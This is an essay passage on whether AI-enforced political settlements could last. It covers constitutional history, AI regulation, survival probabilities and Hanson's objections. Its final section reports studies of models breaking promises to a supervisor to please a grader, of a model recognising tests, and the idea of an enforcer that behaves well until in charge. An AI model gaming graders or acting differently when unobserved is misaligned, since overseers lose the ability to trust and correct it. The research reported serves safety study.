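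South Korea grew about six times as fast as Victorian Britain, and its income per person rose more than fivefold in 26 years. *What Makes Democracies Endure?* calls South Korea and Taiwan exceptional because no other dictatorship that started with an income below $1,000 per person in 1950 had passed $5,000 by 1990. South Korea's politics were unsettled in those years. General Park Chung-hee seized power in 1961, a year after a student-led uprising had brought in a parliamentary government. He introduced a new constitution in 1962 and a much more repressive one in 1972. Another general took over after Park's assassination in 1979 and introduced another constitution in 1980. Mass protests forced a return to direct presidential elections in 1987.

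This history seems to support Huntington. He named students as the main source of South Korea's instability in the early 1960s, after a rapid expansion of education. Students also led many of the protests of 1987. But growth did not cause all the changes, since Park rewrote the constitution in 1972 largely to stay in power. The 1987 constitution has lasted, although the economy kept growing just as fast for most of the next decade. The constitution also survived the financial crisis of 1997 and a president's attempt to impose martial law in December 2024, which the National Assembly voted down within hours.

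Singapore grew slightly faster than South Korea without a coup or a new constitution. The People's Action Party has governed since 1959. The Housing and Development Board, founded in 1960, still builds most of the country's homes, and the compulsory savings scheme that many people use to buy them is even older. These institutions gave most families property they could lose if the system failed. The government also detained opponents without trial and kept tight control of unions and the press. Parliament often changed the rules by amending the existing constitution, for example to introduce multi-member constituencies in 1988 and an elected president in 1991.

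Singapore and South Korea grew at nearly the same rate, so growth can't explain why Singapore kept its constitution while South Korea repeatedly replaced its own. Huntington's emphasis on organisation explains the difference better, because Singapore had a strong ruling party before its boom, while South Korea's best-organised institution was its army. Singapore was also a single city, with no countryside from which millions of its own citizens could migrate. Other differences could matter too, and four successful economies are not a fair sample. They leave out countries like Iran, which also grew very quickly in the 1960s and early 1970s but whose monarchy later fell.

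In all these countries, rulers needed people to work and fight. During the protests of June 1987, the South Korean government considered sending in the army but backed down in the face of opposition, including from some of its own officers. A government with AI soldiers and workers would have had much less reason to back down. The past is therefore a better guide to how institutions cope with new wealth than to how they would cope once rulers no longer needed people to work and fight.

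### How AI rules have changed so far

Recent AI rules offer a small test of how institutions fare while AI advances quickly, and a distinction from research on constitutions helps in judging them. Elkins and colleagues count a change to a constitution as an amendment if it follows the existing procedure, and as a replacement if it doesn't. Amended constitutions usually stay very close to the earlier text, with a correlation of 0.98 across 92 features, compared with 0.53 for replacements.

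| Rule | Adopted | Takes effect | Main revision or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety policy | September 2023 | On adoption | Major rewrites in October 2024 and February 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Mid-2024 | In stages from February 2025 | European Commission proposed delaying some duties |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Yearly reviews of its definitions begin by January 2027 |
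| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Amendments narrowed it and cut its fines |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Audits begin in 2028 |

All five were still in place at the start of December 2026, but they had existed for a combined total of only about eight years. Even if each had a 10% chance of repeal every year, all five would have a 43% chance of surviving that long. Their survival is therefore almost no evidence of whether they will last. Other rules from the same period were revoked, including President Biden's order on AI safety testing.

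The state laws have changed mostly through ordinary bargaining. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The governor agreed to sign it only with amendments that cut the maximum to $1 million and limited the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These changes followed pressure from companies and a wish to match California's law, and were not a response to a new AI capability.

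SB 53 requires a state department to advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers. The legislature still has to act on the advice, so this is slower than the agency with a moving threshold described earlier. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes SB 53's main duties as in force, including publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents within 15 days. Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028, so nobody can yet say how well they work.

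The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, regulates general-purpose models, and sets stricter duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, and delaying the duties for AI built into regulated products by a year. One reason was that, after two years, standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies needed to comply, which illustrates MacAskill and Moorhouse's point about human bottlenecks. The proposal revised the Act but kept its structure.

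Anthropic's policy is the hardest to classify. The first version, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. The February 2026 version dropped that unconditional commitment, on the grounds that pausing alone could leave less careful developers in the lead. It also added regular public risk reports, which METR has since reviewed. Anthropic followed its own procedure and kept the policy's name, so this was formally an amendment, but it removed the promise that most limited what the company could do. South Korea's constitutions are hard to classify for the same reason, because its governments introduced entirely new political systems through what were formally amendments.

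## Whether an AI-enforced settlement could survive continuing change

Some people think nothing will settle, while others think the first settlement could be permanent. They disagree mainly about whether an AI could keep a settlement in place by enforcing it while technology kept changing.

The settlement would not have to be secure from the start. Under MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity, a government uses each secure period to secure another twice as long. Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that a government could spread the cost of stability over many decades while its engineers learned to build more dependable AI. It would not have to know at the outset which values it wanted to make permanent.

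MacAskill points out that surveillance against widely available biological weapons would also help a government stay in power. He thinks the process of settlement could already be under way. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries. If the United States won the race to superintelligence and helped set up AI-enforced institutions based on those values, the founders would have shaped the very distant future even though they had none of the technology for doing so.

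### How the risks add up

Whether a chain of secure terms can continue forever depends on how fast the risk of overthrow falls. If every term carries a 20% risk, the chance of surviving ten terms is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and it goes on shrinking towards zero. If the government instead manages to halve the risk each term, its chance of surviving every term is:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.65

Most of the danger comes early, and a government that survives the first four terms has a better than 97% chance of surviving all the rest.

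In general, a regime has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if its risks of falling in each term add up to a finite number. Risks that start at 20% and halve each term add up to 0.4. The total for a constant risk grows without limit, and the total for a falling risk can too. If the risk is 20% in the first term, and a half and a third of that in the second and third terms, and so on, the total grows without limit and the regime is certain to fall eventually.

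| Risk of overthrow in each term | Survives 10 terms | Survives 100 terms | Survives indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20% | 11% | 1 in 5 billion | 0% |
| 20%, then a half, a third, a quarter of that, and so on | 54% | 34% | 0% |
| Halves each term but never goes below 1% | 63% | 25% | 0% |
| Halves each term without limit | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Continuing change matters if it keeps the risk from falling. If new inventions or rivals kept the risk at 1% a term or higher, about three quarters of regimes would be gone after a hundred terms, and none would last forever. Nobody could tell this from the early record, because the chance of surviving ten terms is almost the same with the 1% floor as without it.

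The table counts terms, and in MacAskill's example each term is twice as long as the one before, so seventeen terms would cover more than a million years. A regime with a constant 5% risk of falling in each term would fail the mathematical test for permanence, because it would be certain to fall eventually. But it would have about a 42% chance of lasting all seventeen terms, which is longer than any institution in history has lasted.

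But longer terms are harder to secure, because more happens in them. If the danger came from inventions that arrived at a steady rate, each term would bring twice as many as the last. To halve the risk per term, the government would have to cut the danger from each invention to a quarter of its level in the previous term. If the pace of invention also doubled each term, it would have to cut the danger to an eighth. This source of risk would end only at technological maturity, or if the government stopped people from inventing.

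A settlement can also end without an overthrow, if its rulers' motives change. Jacob Watts, commenting on MacAskill's post about escape velocity, notes that the argument seems to hold those motives constant. Mikhail Gorbachev took over a one-party state that faced no serious challenge at home, and began to loosen its controls himself. AI enforcers would remove this possibility only if their own goals stayed fixed.

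### Halting discovery or continuing to learn

An AI enforcer could keep its goals fixed by halting discovery, so that few unfamiliar cases arose. But rivals who kept inventing might overtake it, and a society that stopped too early could not leave the Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable. The enforcer could instead keep learning, and risk learning something that changed its goals.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest ways to learn safely besides consulting copies of the original AI. To teach a trusted AI a new skill, engineers would look for the smallest change that provided the skill, then test the result. When the institution wanted a more capable AI, it could build one only slightly stronger than its testers and have several of them check each decision.

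Some cases are impossible to test in advance. For example, an AI could behave well until someone showed it the factors of a particular huge number, which its testers could not calculate. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the AI closely whenever it received such an unprecedented input. If engineers understood its internal workings well enough, they could also make it believe it was not being tested and see what it did.

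Learning might also undo the settlement for good reasons. If careful moral reasoning led everyone to the same conclusions, enforcers that kept reasoning would reach them too, whatever their founders had wanted. Finnveden and colleagues accept that only institutions that refused to investigate certain philosophical questions could then preserve very different values.

A single dominant power could choose to halt, but only if it made everyone else halt too. If it stopped growing with 99 times the resources of everyone outside its control, outsiders whose resources grew by 30% a year would catch up in under eighteen years, and those growing by 3% a year would catch up in about 155. The dominant power might also prefer an older kind of AI with more stable goals, and would then have to stop anyone from building a better kind. Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about cybersecurity, since a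 hack might do worldwide damage in a centralised world but not in a decentralised one.

Several competing powers would find it harder to stop their AIs from learning. Suppose two powers care only about preserving their own settlements. Over a decade, a power whose AI keeps learning has a 2% risk that the AI's goals will change. A power that halts its AI's learning avoids this risk, but has a 30% risk of being overtaken and overthrown if the other power doesn't halt. If both halt, neither faces either risk.

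Each power will halt if it puts the chance that the other is secretly continuing below 2/30, or about 6.7%. At 5%, for instance, halting carries a risk of 0.05 × 30% = 1.5%, which is less than the 2% risk from learning. If a second rival also has a 5% chance of secretly continuing, the chance that at least one of them does is 9.75%. This raises the risk of halting to about 2.9%, so it becomes safer to keep learning. If every power keeps learning and the risk stays at 2% a decade, each has only about a 13% chance of keeping its original goals for a thousand years.

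Better supervision could reduce that 2%, but competition leaves less time for it. Finnveden and colleagues argued that developers could study an AI for years before relying on it, but they assumed a dominant power that could ban competing systems. Competing powers would be under pressure to use their newest AI before they understood it.

Strong defences would help a settlement survive. If a power that fell behind faced only a 1% risk of overthrow, halting would be safer than learning whatever the others learned. A treaty could also work if each side could check that the others had stopped.

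### Hanson's objections

Hanson doubts that AI would freeze a society's values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that immortality does not give an organisation stable values or control over others. Firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age either, but it "consistently rots". Individual bacteria, which biologists until recently thought were immortal, compete constantly.

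Organisations change partly because their members do. A reader commenting on Hanson's post gives the example of firms that decline after their founders leave. Finnveden and colleagues point out that individuals' goals change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. These tendencies probably helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and developers who understood training well enough might leave most of them out of an AI. But they could not make it ignore all new information, because then it could not do its job.

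Software rot is a better analogy for what might go wrong. An old program often stops working because the operating system has changed, and it may still run on a simulated version of the old machine. An enforcer that controlled its surroundings might likewise avoid rot, whereas one that had to deal with a changing world would need constant updates, each of which could introduce an error. Hanson's objection is therefore more convincing if change continues than if the enforcer can stop it.

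Hanson also thinks only one of MacAskill's routes to world domination looks remotely capable of working: a "foom", in which a single AI quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity. He considers this unlikely.

MacAskill's later essay relies on a less extreme process, in which accelerating growth makes a small lead decisive. Suppose a leading country's capability after *t* years is 1/(10 − *t*), and a rival follows the same path one year later, at 1/(11 − *t*). The leader starts out 10% ahead. After nine years it is twice as capable as its rival, and after 9.9 years it is eleven times as capable, although the rival is still only a year behind. If both had instead doubled their capability every year, still a year apart, the leader would have stayed twice as capable.

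Real growth would level off at some point, and the rival could then catch up, so the leader would have to use its advantage before that happened. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress in 2026 could not yet sustain its own acceleration, so this kind of growth remains hypothetical.

Finnveden and colleagues do not need a takeoff, because they assume most of the world's powers agree to set up the institution together. That avoids Hanson's objection, but rivals would have to reach an agreement while power was shifting between them.

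Hanson's other main argument, like Karnofsky's, is that competition may decide which values last, rather than any founder. But Finnveden and colleagues expect a society's values to have less effect on how well it competes once AI does the work. A human society that discourages science tends to fall behind, but an AI serving a religious order could design factories and weapons just as well as one serving a secular republic.

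Some values are expensive to act on, though. A country whose economy grew by 8% a year because it spent heavily on its citizens would, after a century, be about a sixth the size of a rival that started out equal and grew by 10%. It could postpone the spending until it was safe from rivals, but citizens who needed help in the meantime would go without it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that one could reasonably argue for a future in which competition favours whatever reproduces best.

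Hanson adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so nothing would last forever. Finnveden and colleagues also allow for alien competitors, but a billion years is about 200,000 times as long as states have existed.

### Whether AI keeps the goals its developers intend

Making an AI's goals permanent is useful only if developers have given it the right ones. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies one way they can fail to do so. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it thinks the grader rewards. Its behaviour looks the same either way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

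To tell these apart, Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs by training them on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

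Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, but only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the earlier version and by about 68 in the later one.

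Models also sided with the grader increasingly often on coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it correctly identified which of these each model had been trained to please.

Reward-seeking would be a serious fault in an AI enforcer. Højmark and colleagues expect it to be most dangerous where oversight is missing or has lost its leverage, and nobody would have much leverage over an AI that controlled the army. A reward-seeking AI might uphold the constitution in every test because it expected the testers to reward that, then behave differently once it was in charge. Further training might only teach it more about what testers reward. However, the experiment covered coding tasks and models without safety training, so it does not show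 how often models that companies release behave this way.

The evidence on released models is not very reassuring either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that severe, undetected misalignment affecting its models' behaviour in general was very unlikely. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because training or safeguards had made them safe. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

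Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, but its reasoning matters for AI enforcement. An AI able to govern a country would have to be highly capable, so limited ability could no longer be the reason for trusting it. Anthropic also acknowledges that its models' tendencies might change suddenly as it makes them larger.

Models increasingly recognise tests, too. Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test and acting differently because of it. It found strong signs in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Anthropic gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. Finnveden and colleagues expect that testers as capable as the AI being tested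 could design tests it would not recognise, but developers cannot yet do this reliably.

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to say confidently how high the risk could be even a few months ahead. Permanent enforcement would require that confidence over a far longer period.

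These findings concern present systems, and developers who put stability first and had plenty of time and money might eventually build more stable ones. But a government that wanted to make the first settlement after an intelligence explosion permanent would have to use whatever AI it had then, and might have to replace it often.

Each replacement would be another chance to get the goals wrong. If every new enforcer had a 5% chance of a serious undetected flaw, the chance that twenty in a row were sound would be about 36%. The government could avoid this by keeping an enforcer it had tested thoroughly, as long as no rival was building a better one.
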